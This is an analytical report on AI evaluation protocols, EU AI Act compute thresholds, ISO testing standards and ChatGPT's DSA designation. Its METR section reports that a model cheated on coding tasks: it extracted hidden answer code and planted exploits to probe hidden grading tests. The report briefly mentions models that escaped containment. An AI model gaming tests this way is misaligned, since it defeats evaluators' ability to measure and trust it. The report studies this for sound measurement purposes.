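The number of attempts matters because a model rarely gives the same answer every time. If it solves a task on 10 per cent of attempts, it has a 65 per cent chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts. The higher figure may suit a risk assessment better, since a criminal can try ten times too. A company can also repeat the whole test and publish the best run. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of three points, the best of five runs will on average be about 3.5 points too high. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use the term "benchmaxxing"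 for re-running tests under different conditions until the score improves.

A protocol also needs to limit how much computing a model can use during a test, because models usually do better when they can reason for longer. Without a limit, a rich company can raise its score by spending more on computing. But if the limit is too low, testers can miss something that a well-funded attacker could do with the model.

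Models sometimes cheat on tests. METR (2026), an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. A protocol has to define cheating for its own tasks and specify how testers look for it and score it. Otherwise one tester will count a stolen answer as a success and another as a failure.

Test items can also leak into a model's training data, and the model may then recall answers instead of working them out. Testers can keep the items secret, but then outsiders cannot check them for mistakes. A higher score on public items than on hidden ones is a warning sign of leakage but does not prove it. Sol scored 13.3 per cent on the public games and 7.8 per cent on the hidden ones, which could also mean that the public games are easier.

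A score needs a margin of error. If a model answers 60 per cent of 50 independent questions correctly, the 95 per cent margin on its score is about 14 points either way. With 1,000 questions, it is about 3 points. Readers cannot calculate the margin if the company withholds the number of questions. Reuel and Hardy found that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-6 Astra gave a hallucination rate but "doesn't even include the number of test items".

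### A time horizon of 11 or 270 hours

METR's best-known measure is the 50 per cent time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR measures length by how long the task takes a person, not how long it takes the model. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave Sol more than 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day.

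In June 2026 METR published three estimates for Sol, all from the same attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any other public model it had tested on the same harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In other cases, it put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests used to grade it.

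The way testers score cheating can greatly change a result. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solves it honestly three times, fails honestly three times and cheats four times. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the testers discard the four attempts. Depending on the scoring, the task is therefore beyond the model's 50 per cent horizon, within it or exactly on it. If the model had cheated all ten times, discarding those attempts would have left no data for the task. This happened to METR with several of its most informative long tasks, which helps explain the very wide interval around 71 hours.

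METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so under a protocol fixed beforehand it would report 11.3 hours. That figure puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos. But reporting only that figure would have hidden the record level of cheating, which is itself a reason for concern in a model that works with little supervision. It would also have hidden how little METR knew about what the model could do without cheating. A model that cheats on a task might still have been able to solve it properly, so 11.3 hours may be too low, and in a risk assessment it is more dangerous to underestimate a model's ability than to overestimate it.

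The rule also depends on the tester detecting cheating. An undetected cheat counts as a success, so a model whose cheating is harder to detect would get a longer horizon under the same rule. A protocol should require the tester to publish its detection method and the share of attempts it marked as cheating alongside the main figure.

METR considered none of its three estimates robust. It still judged that Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A fixed rule would have made the published number comparable without making it a good measurement.

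### One model, two harnesses

ARC Prize, the foundation behind ARC-AGI-3, tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both sets of results on the day OpenAI launched the model in September 2026. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same simple interface and lets the model choose which notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condense long conversations instead of dropping the oldest parts. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the score and total cost at each level of reasoning effort.

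| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

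The scores measure how efficiently the model plays compared with people, so 62.7 per cent is not the share of games it solved. OpenAI estimated from official records that the average human tester would score 48 per cent, even though people can solve all the games.

The two headline figures, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, come from different levels of effort as well as different harnesses, and each is the best of six runs. The harness accounts for a gap of 35.9 points at maximum effort and 80.5 points at low effort. A protocol that fixed only the effort, or only the harness, would still leave a lot of room for scores to vary. A budget in dollars would not replace a limit on effort. With the Standard harness, the run at maximum effort was the cheapest of the six, perhaps because a model that thinks less about each move needs more moves.

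After the launch, many people compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the Standard harness. The Next Web made the same comparison and later corrected it. Astra scored 62.7 per cent on the Standard harness, so the like-for-like improvement is smaller but still very large. If ARC Prize had allowed only results from the Standard harness, at maximum effort and on the hidden games, it would have published 62.7 per cent and avoided the confusion.

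It would also have hidden what customers could do with the model. Any software developer can use the features in the adapter, and OpenAI uses them in its own products. OpenAI had already made this argument in July, when two settings raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent. Without those settings, the harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. OpenAI has an interest in the higher score, but its argument is sound for anyone who wants to know what a model can do in practice. For a risk assessment, this is probably the more important point, because an attacker has no reason to choose a plain harness.

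ARC Prize now reports both results with clear labels, which seems the right model for a protocol. One result would come from a common setting and be used to compare companies. The other would come from the strongest setting the testers can build and be used to judge risk. Headlines should not substitute one for the other.

### ISO/IEC 42119-8

SC 42 is drafting ISO/IEC 42119-8, a document on how to test generative AI. It belongs to a series on AI testing that also includes an overview and a part on red teaming. The proposal, BSI's *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, limits the document to systems that take text prompts and produce text, such as chatbots, summarisers and code generators. In the fraud case, it would cover the false messages but not the imitated voices.

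The document will contain definitions, requirements and guidance on assessing quality, which here includes safety. It will explain how benchmarking and red teaming complement each other and how to analyse, interpret and document results. In this document, red teaming means attacking a system through its prompts and excludes techniques such as data poisoning.

The proposal promises results that others can reproduce and compare, but it rules out specific quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. One company could use 50 prompts and another 5,000, and both could comply. The document would still help if it required both companies to publish how many prompts they used, since readers could then calculate the margins of error. It may help less with tests like METR's, because the proposal's examples do not include agents that carry out long tasks on their own.

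Singapore sponsors the project. In *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts* (2026), its media and enterprise agencies, IMDA and EnterpriseSG, say it builds on Singapore's own testing tools, including the AI Verify toolkit. The editor is James Gealy of SaferAI, according to Z/Yen's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). SaferAI also scores developers' safety frameworks, and Gealy co-edits the European standard on AI risk management.

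Progress has been slow. The ballot on the proposal closed on 10 June 2025, according to the Serbian standards institute (ISS) in *ISO/IEC NP TS 42119-8*, and work began that September. In June 2026 ISO still listed the project at stage 20.00, the registration of a new project, and noted that a working group had prepared a draft. SC 42 had not yet voted on it.

Singapore's agencies call it the first international standard of its kind, but ISO lists it as a Technical Specification, which goes through a faster procedure than a full standard. Lee Wan Sie, a Singapore official, said at the February 2026 panel that she hoped to get the country's work on testing through ISO within a year, which would be tight even under the faster procedure.

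Biometric Update's *BSI launches AI assurance schemes spanning biometrics, LLMs and risk management* reports that BSI has already begun selling independent performance tests of applications built on language models, starting in October 2026.

### MLCommons and the government institutes

MLCommons contributes working benchmarks as well as advice to the drafting of ISO/IEC 42119-8. MLPerf measures the performance of AI systems, and AILuminate measures their safety. Two other parts of the ISO series already cite MLCommons benchmarks as examples of standardised testing.

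Weiss said that an MLCommons benchmark estimates how likely a particular risky behaviour is under stated conditions. MLCommons does not declare the system safe, and the buyer decides whether that likelihood is low enough. In the fraud case, the benchmark would give the developer a better figure for part of its calculation, but someone else would still set the €15m tolerance.

MLCommons is open to outsiders, but taking part requires time and money. It quotes the saying that "standards are made by those in the room". Some participants have products to sell, including Microsoft, which works with MLCommons on benchmarks.

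Government institutes have less of a commercial stake. Ten of them belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. The network completed its first guidance document on best practice in July 2026.

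Its members also ran joint tests in November 2024 and February 2025, which the ISO proposal cites as examples of combining several test methods. Joint testing can reveal gaps in a protocol that drafting alone cannot. If two institutes run the same model under the same written protocol and get different scores, the protocol has left some detail unspecified, and they can look for it before a committee turns the text into a standard.

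China takes part in SC 42 but is not a member of the network. The institutes could therefore reach agreement more quickly, while an ISO text would cover more of the countries that build leading models. ITU may provide another forum. According to ITU's *AI Standards for Global Impact*, a group at one of its workshops proposed holding early discussions on ITU platforms and producing technical reports on trustworthy testing.

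### Fixing the protocol or fixing the tests

There is a good case for standardising the tests themselves. A company allowed to choose its own benchmark can pick an easy one and still follow every rule on harnesses, attempts and margins of error. Shared tests also save small companies the cost of building their own.

But tests can become outdated quickly. In late July 2026, Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard was 7.8 per cent. About five weeks later, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the same type of harness, and all six of its scores with the adapter were between 96.7 and 99.9 per cent. The ballot on a Technical Specification takes longer than that, at eight weeks. A benchmark is saturated when a model scores so close to the maximum that the benchmark can no longer distinguish it from a better one. ARC-AGI-3 therefore has little room left to measure improvement when the adapter is used.

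METR had the same difficulty with its coding tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November update, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. If ISO had adopted METR's June tasks as a standard, it would have been out of date within five months. Publishing the tasks would also have made leakage more likely.

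A test protocol lasts longer than individual tests, just as process standards outlast more detailed specifications. Chris Meserole, who heads the Frontier Model Forum, made a similar point at the February panel. He represents developers, who would keep more freedom under a process standard, but the benchmarks' record supports his point. ISO could standardise the protocol and the test report, and let an institute or a consortium maintain the tests and publish numbered versions. A regulator could then require companies to use a particular version, and change it without waiting for an ISO ballot.

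Results from a new version of a test aren't directly comparable with results from the old one. When statisticians change the basket of goods in a price index, they handle the same problem by calculating the index with both baskets for an overlapping period. Testers could likewise run several models on both versions of a test before retiring the old one. This would work only while the old version still distinguished between the models, so testers would have to start before scores on it saturated.

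The report should also record later corrections. Fortune found that OpenAI had changed five figures in its launch post for Astra after publication, including a hallucination rate that it changed from 4.2 per cent to 2 per cent and then back. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often shift in the final hours before a launch, and suggested that companies say what changed whenever they revise a published figure. A standard could require this with almost no extra work.

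Comparable test results can still be poor predictors of performance in real work. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a computer can score them, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI managing much shorter tasks in real work than on benchmarks. Part of this gap may come from the choice of tasks, since work at two technology companies differs from METR's tasks. The objection is still serious for risk assessment, and developers can test it by monitoring their systems after release.

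## Designating AI models as posing systemic risk

Test scores change with the harness, the number of attempts and the treatment of cheating, so they are an awkward basis for a legal duty. For general-purpose models, the EU AI Act relies first on a simpler measure, the amount of computation used in training. The Act treats a model trained with more than a set amount as a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk" unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider is the company that develops the model and places it on the EU market. The provider of a model in this class must evaluate it, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattack. Open-source models in this class also lose the exemptions from documentation duties that apply to other open-source models.

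Articles 51 and 52 govern how a model is classified as posing systemic risk and how it loses that classification. The 2026 Omnibus amended neither article. The European Commission's online edition of the Act highlights every amended passage, and there are none in either article (*Article 51*). The Omnibus also did not postpone the duties for general-purpose models (Mondaq, *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*, 2026). Those duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. For models already on the market when the duties began, providers have until August 2027 to comply.

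### The capability test and the compute presumption

Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a general-purpose AI model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. Assessors should judge this with suitable technical tools, including benchmarks, but the Act doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or what score qualifies. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers).

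The definition changes with the technology, since a model that matched the best in 2024 may be far behind two years later. The numerical threshold changes only when the Commission amends it by a delegated act, which updates details of a law without reopening the whole text. Article 51 requires the Commission to do this whenever the threshold no longer reflects the state of the art. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold within months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. In the July text, the threshold is still 10^25.

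### Estimating a model's compute

Developers of language models commonly use a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are a model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it learns from. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

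Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12), or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, almost four times the threshold. Digital Magazin's *Neu*, a German trade article, reports that the Austrian regulator RTR puts the model at about the same total. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Its developer would have to train it on almost 24 trillion tokens to exceed the threshold.

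The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) accept this formula for some large "dense" models, which use every parameter for every token. Many models are instead mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. For a mixture-of-experts model that has 400 billion parameters, uses 40 billion at a time and trains on 15 trillion tokens, counting all the parameters gives 3.6 × 10^25 operations, while counting only the active ones gives 3.6 × 10^24. The second figure is closer to the number of operations the chips perform, and it fits the guidelines' more general method, which multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass. A company that used the formula with all the parameters would therefore put this model in the wrong class.

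A provider can also estimate the number of operations from its hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The guidelines list a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second for an Nvidia H100 chip and assume that it runs at half that speed. At that rate, 10,000 chips would reach 10^25 operations in just over 23 days.

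A company may use any method if it believes the resulting estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. This margin doesn't affect the first two examples, because the larger model would still be above the line and the smaller one below it. But a model reported at 8 × 10^24 might have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the line. A provider this close to the line has a reason to estimate low. Under the guidelines, it should document its assumptions and keep monitoring its compute use.

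### What goes into the count

The Act counts cumulative compute, which under *Recital 111* of its explanatory preamble includes pre-training (the long first run that gives a model its general abilities), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the guidelines, providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. They can leave out compute used for tests such as red teaming, and for failed experiments that only informed the researchers.

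**Fine-tuning** is further training on a smaller set of examples. If the original provider does it, even after release, the compute counts toward the same model's total. If another company does it, that company becomes the provider of a new model if it uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For the 405-billion-parameter model, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original figure must instead use a third of the legal threshold, about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For this model, it would therefore take on a provider's duties at roughly a quarter of the compute otherwise required.

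The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach the one-third threshold. The threshold is also a poor guide to danger, because removing a model's refusals takes very little fine-tuning. In the fraud case, a criminal group could remove the safeguards for a tiny fraction of the model's training cost. Under the guidelines, the threshold is only indicative, and the underlying test is whether a modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk.

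**Synthetic data** is training data generated by a model. A provider must count the compute used to generate it, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. This can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. Suppose the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model takes 1 trillion of its 15 trillion training tokens from the 405-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so this adds only 0.8 × 10^24, for a total of 7.1 × 10^24. If the developer instead generated 10 trillion tokens and kept the best tenth, this would add 8.1 × 10^24 and bring the total to 1.44 × 10^25, well above the threshold, even though the model's size and number of training tokens would be the same. Read literally, the exemption for public data would let the developer get back under the threshold by publishing the generated text.

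**Distillation** trains a small model to imitate a larger one. The provider doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. This is practical because one large model may be distilled into dozens of smaller ones, and each would otherwise have to count all of that compute. But a distilled model can acquire much of the larger model's ability while its own compute count stays low.

**Reinforcement learning** trains a model by having it attempt tasks and rewarding the attempts that succeed. The guidelines have no separate entry for it, but attempts that help to train the model fall under the general rule. If each token in these attempts takes two operations per parameter to generate and six more to train on, 6.6 trillion tokens would bring the 70-billion-parameter model from 6.3 × 10^24 operations to the threshold. Many such systems use a second model to score the attempts. The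 guidelines exempt the compute for training this second model but don't mention the compute for running it, which can be substantial.

### Notification and rebuttal

The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition or learning that it will meet it. Companies reserve chips for a large training run well in advance, so under the guidelines, they should estimate the total compute before the run begins. If a developer approves a plan for the 405-billion-parameter model on 1 March, its notification is due by 15 March, even though the model does not yet exist. The notification should give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimation method.

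A provider that disagrees with the classification can send its arguments with the notification. It must show that, exceptionally, the model does not present systemic risks despite meeting the condition. The most promising argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The provider would support this with benchmark results, or with forecast results if training is unfinished. The guidelines strongly advise adding details such as the model's design, training data and expected use of tools. The Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, so a provider has a much stronger case for a model at 1.2 × 10^25 with mediocre scores than for one at 10^26.

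Safeguards do not help a provider avoid classification. In the Commission's view, a model with excellent filters still poses the risk that they are meant to contain. This corresponds to the distinction in ISO 31000 between risk before and after treatment. Classification is based on the risk before treatment, and the provider can use its safeguards later to meet its duties.

The duties apply while the Commission considers the provider's arguments. Before rejecting them, the Commission must send the provider a draft decision and hear its reply. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider, but the provider must notify it again if the facts change substantially. The law describes successful rebuttals as exceptional. But if tens of models cross an old threshold, many will be some way behind the leaders, and their providers will have a reasonable argument. The Commission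 could then spend much of its time on exceptions.

### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can itself designate a model as posing systemic risk in two situations. First, it can do so if the provider should have notified it that the model met the condition but did not. The provider's duties then apply from the day the model met the condition, and the provider may also be fined. Second, the Commission can designate a model that does not meet the condition if it concludes, using the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models that do. The duties then start when the Commission informs the provider. This second route is the only way to classify a model that is below the compute threshold and lacks high-impact capabilities by the ordinary test.

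The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the AI Act's scientific panel. The panel has 60 independent experts who serve for two years, and its remit includes model classification, according to The Brussels Times' *EU launches expert bodies to guide AI Act enforcement*. The Commission appointed the experts only in June 2026, so nobody could send an alert for most of the first year that the Act's duties for these models applied.

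There is no public sign so far that the Commission has designated a model below the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of a meeting on 23 November 2026, mentions first enforcement actions without listing them. It also reports that the panel contributed questions to information requests that the AI Office, the Commission's AI department, sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that had escaped containment. It mentions no alert or designation. Any such designation should appear in the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and keep up to date.

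A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months. It must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission upholds the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. A leading model can fall behind in six months, which would be a new reason for reassessment.

### The Annex XIII criteria

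Annex XIII lists seven criteria. It does not weight them or say how many a model must meet.

| Criterion | How an assessor could measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | Count them in the model's files | A mixture of experts uses only some at a time |
| Quality or size of the training data | Count the tokens and check a sample for errors and duplicates | No agreed measure of quality exists |
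| Training compute | Use the formula or chip records, or else cost, time or energy | Chips differ in price and efficiency |
| Types of input and output | List them, then compare the model with the best of its type | A leader in biology may be average at everything else |
| Capabilities, including adaptability, autonomy and access to tools | Test the model on set tasks, with and without tools | Results depend on the protocol |
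| Reach in the EU market | Count registered business users | Many firms use a model through another company's product |
| Registered end-users | Count accounts | People who download an open model need no account |

The first three criteria describe what went into a model. They help when a provider's compute count is missing or doubtful, but add little to the compute threshold. The next two, which cover a model's inputs and outputs and its capabilities, matter more for efficient models. Inputs and outputs include specialised data such as biological sequences. The European Commission advises companies in an FAQ that autonomy or tool use can be decisive. An assessor could measure autonomy by the length of the tasks a model completes without help, as METR does, and adaptability by its success on tasks unlike those in its training.

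The last two criteria concern reach. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once its provider has made it available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. Reach is a different measure of importance from the earlier criteria, closer to the one that other laws apply to large platforms.

Suppose the model in the fraud case has 70 billion parameters and 12,000 European business customers. It is below the compute threshold, but it would meet the presumption about reach, and its ability to imitate voices would count among its outputs. The Commission could reasonably examine it. The Commission could also consider the developer's figure of €19.2m a year when judging the model's impact, but none of the seven criteria in the annex requires an estimate of expected harm.

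### California and New York

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on transparency in frontier AI, sets its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, ten times higher than the EU AI Act's. Llama 3 405B is therefore above the European threshold and well below the Californian one. SB 53 reserves its fullest duties for developers whose annual revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500m. New York's RAISE Act, as amended in 2026, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. The revenue test exempts small developers from these duties but does not depend on a model's capabilities, so a start-up with a very capable model would have lighter duties in California than a large company with the same model. The AI Act's threshold takes no account of revenue.

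The counting rules differ as well. SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in a different number format. It covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes that the developer makes. Its counting clause does not mention synthetic data, so the 8.1 × 10^24 operations used to generate text in the earlier example clearly count in the EU but may not in California.

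Unlike the EU's rules, SB 53 also gives developers no way to rebut a model's classification and regulators no power to designate individual models below the threshold. This makes the law more predictable, but a distilled model with dangerous abilities would stay outside the definition until the legislature changed it. New York's legislature tried to address this in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, which also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of more than $5m.

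### The case for and against a compute threshold

The best argument for using training compute is that it can be estimated from the developer's plans before training starts. A regulator that relies on tests must wait until there is a model to test, and by then the developer may already be using it internally. The compute figure is also hard to dispute, because chips, running time and electricity leave records that an auditor can compare, and the model's behavior cannot change it. It is also easy to calculate, which matters for the many companies that only need to confirm that they are far below the threshold.

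Compute is also a reasonable proxy for capability within one generation of technology. More training compute tends to make models better, which is why developers spend more on it. The Act's preamble calls compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and says that benchmarks and other indicators should supplement it.

A compute threshold is a problematic test because the relation between compute and capability changes. Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year. A model that needed 2 × 10^25 operations would need 5 × 10^24 two years later, and an equally capable successor would escape the presumption. Digital Magazin also objects that an efficient model below the threshold may have more dangerous abilities than a wasteful one just above it. The rule on distillation adds to the problem, as does the compute used while a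 model is running. GPT-6 Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, varied widely with its reasoning effort, although its training compute was the same.

As a fixed compute threshold ages, it captures more models that are no longer near the frontier and misses efficient models with abilities that once required 10^25 operations. Raising the threshold to 10^26 would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, and lowering it would do the reverse. Because no single number can fix both, the Act also lets providers rebut the presumption of systemic risk and lets the Commission designate models below the threshold.

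This design seems sound as long as the Commission uses all of it. Compute is a good trigger for closer review of a model but a poor final measure of its risk. If the Commission never designates a model below the compute threshold, the European system will in practice be much like California's with a lower threshold. Detection is the weak point, because providers below the threshold have no duty to notify the Commission, which must find the efficient models itself with the panel's help.

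### What a standard could settle

ISO, IEC and CEN-CENELEC appear to have no standard for counting training compute. The closest equivalent is the annex to the Commission's guidelines. The annex drew on a pool of outside experts that the Commission's Joint Research Centre convened to study how to classify models (JRC, 2025). One of the pool's six reports deals with compute thresholds. But the guidelines don't bind providers, the Commission can revise them at any time, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

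A standards body could clarify whether to count the compute used in running a scoring model during reinforcement learning, how to treat mixtures of experts, and whether a developer that publishes its own synthetic data may exclude the compute used to generate it. It could narrow the 30 per cent margin for finished models, since that allowance mainly suits estimates made before training ends. It could also prescribe records, such as a log of chip hours for each stage of training, so that an auditor could repeat the calculation. For designating models below the compute threshold, it could supply test protocols for autonomy and tool use.

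Raising the compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 floating-point operations would free some companies from risk assessments and incident reports, but it would also expose the public to any risks those assessments might have caught. Engineers can calculate how many models each threshold would cover, but that calculation cannot settle how many it should cover. Annex XIII requires a similar judgment, such as whether a model with 12,000 business users and the ability to imitate voices poses systemic risk. Both decisions, like the choice of risk tolerance, belong to a public authority.

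The EU, California and New York could share a method of counting training compute without agreeing on a threshold. A developer could then calculate one total, such as 3.8 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and submit it to all three. The EU would still classify the model and the two states would not, because their thresholds differ.

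## Designating AI services and companies as systemically important

The AI Act's rules on systemic risk apply to models. A public authority can instead designate a service, such as a chatbot, or a whole company, and this choice determines which risks the designation covers. The developer in the fraud case, for example, sells its model to 12,000 European businesses but has no app of its own, so a rule based on the number of people using a service would not cover it.

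Designating a model works best for harm caused by its capabilities, because the duties can begin before anyone uses it. It works less well for harm that depends on how many people use the model, since a mediocre model in a popular app can mislead more people than a much more capable one with few users. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online intermediaries, designates services instead. Its strictest tier covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. But a designated service may use the same model as many business products that are not designated.

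Designating a company makes most sense when the danger is its failure or market power. If a developer goes bankrupt or loses its data centres to a cyberattack, all its products may stop on the same day. However, a start-up with a dangerous model can be too small to qualify, as with California's revenue test. The EU's Digital Markets Act, a competition law, designates a company as a "gatekeeper" for particular services. Macfarlanes' *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026) notes that Google's parent, Alphabet, has been a gatekeeper since September 2023 for eight services, including Google Search and Android.

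### How ChatGPT became a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the DSA, making it the first AI chatbot in this tier. The Commission designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms the same day, which brought the total to 28 services.

The DSA requires search engines to publish their EU user numbers at least every six months. OpenAI's figures cover only ChatGPT's web search feature, which launched in October 2024. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* gives the first two figures below, and *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) gives the third. Search Engine Journal (2026) reports the fourth, which was the basis for the designation. The last comes from *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, a help page OpenAI updated after the designation.

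| Period ending | Average monthly EU users of ChatGPT search |
|---|---|
| October 2024 | 11.2 million |
| March 2025 | 41.3 million |
| September 2025 | 120.4 million |
| March 2026 | 159.1 million |
| September 2026 | 185.6 million |

The count was far above the threshold by October 2025, yet the Commission took another ten months to act. It was still assessing the case in April 2026, according to *OpenAI user growth revives questions over classification under EU digital law* (Brandstätter, 2026). The difficulty was deciding whether a chatbot that writes its own answers is a search engine.

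The DSA defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter queries to search "in principle, all websites" and returns results "in any format". The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* says that ChatGPT responds to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies. This is convincing for the search feature, since "in any format" could cover a written summary, and Lorente and Gardhouse point out that the AI Act's preamble anticipates chatbots working as search engines.

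The other label was "online platform", the category for social networks and marketplaces. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that this label would have helped OpenAI. Platform law protects companies from liability for content their users upload, so calling ChatGPT a platform would have implied that its answers were someone else's content. Stan probably gives the label too much weight. The DSA's protection for hosting depends on who provided the information, and a user who asks a question has not provided the answer. Lorente and Gardhouse also treat search engines as hosting services, so on their view OpenAI could try the same defence under either label.

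A chatbot's designation may depend on whether it is part of another service. According to a Commission source cited in Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform*, the conclusion would have been different if ChatGPT had been part of a social network, as xAI's Grok is. Two chatbots with similar abilities could therefore fall under different parts of the law.

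### The duties due by January 2027

OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties. It must assess the systemic risks that ChatGPT poses in the EU, such as harm to minors or elections, and take proportionate measures against them. It must repeat the assessment every year and before introducing any function likely to have a critical impact on these risks, as Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) explains. This could be demanding for a company that often updates its models, because an update can change how ChatGPT answers everyone while the app looks the same. There is little guidance on which changes would have a critical impact, and a standards body could usefully supply some.

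OpenAI must also pay for an independent audit every year and set up a compliance function separate from its operations. It must keep a public archive of the advertisements it shows, which it had begun placing in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation. The Commission supervises OpenAI's compliance together with Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, and can fine the company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover.

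Researchers may gain the most from designation. Those vetted by the authorities can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can use whatever data is publicly accessible on the service. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) describes how AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch could now investigate the same question for ChatGPT.

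These duties are expensive. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), which argued for the designation, cites two estimates of the cost for one large platform. The research centre of the technology lobby CCIA estimates $150m, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, estimates €260m a year. Costs on this scale would ruin most small chatbot companies, which is a good reason for a user threshold.

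### Which conversations the duties cover

It isn't clear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan, drawing on reporting by Politico, gives the example of a user asking ChatGPT about a local election. The DSA should apply if the user asks for the candidates' names, but it may not apply if the user then discusses whom to vote for, although that discussion is more likely to influence the vote.

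ChatGPT uses search on 46 per cent of queries, according to a figure cited by Lorente and Gardhouse. On a narrow reading of the new duties, about half of its answers could therefore fall outside them. Because the model triggers searches itself, one conversation could move in and out of scope several times without the user noticing. OpenAI could also reduce the share of answers covered by training its models to search less often.

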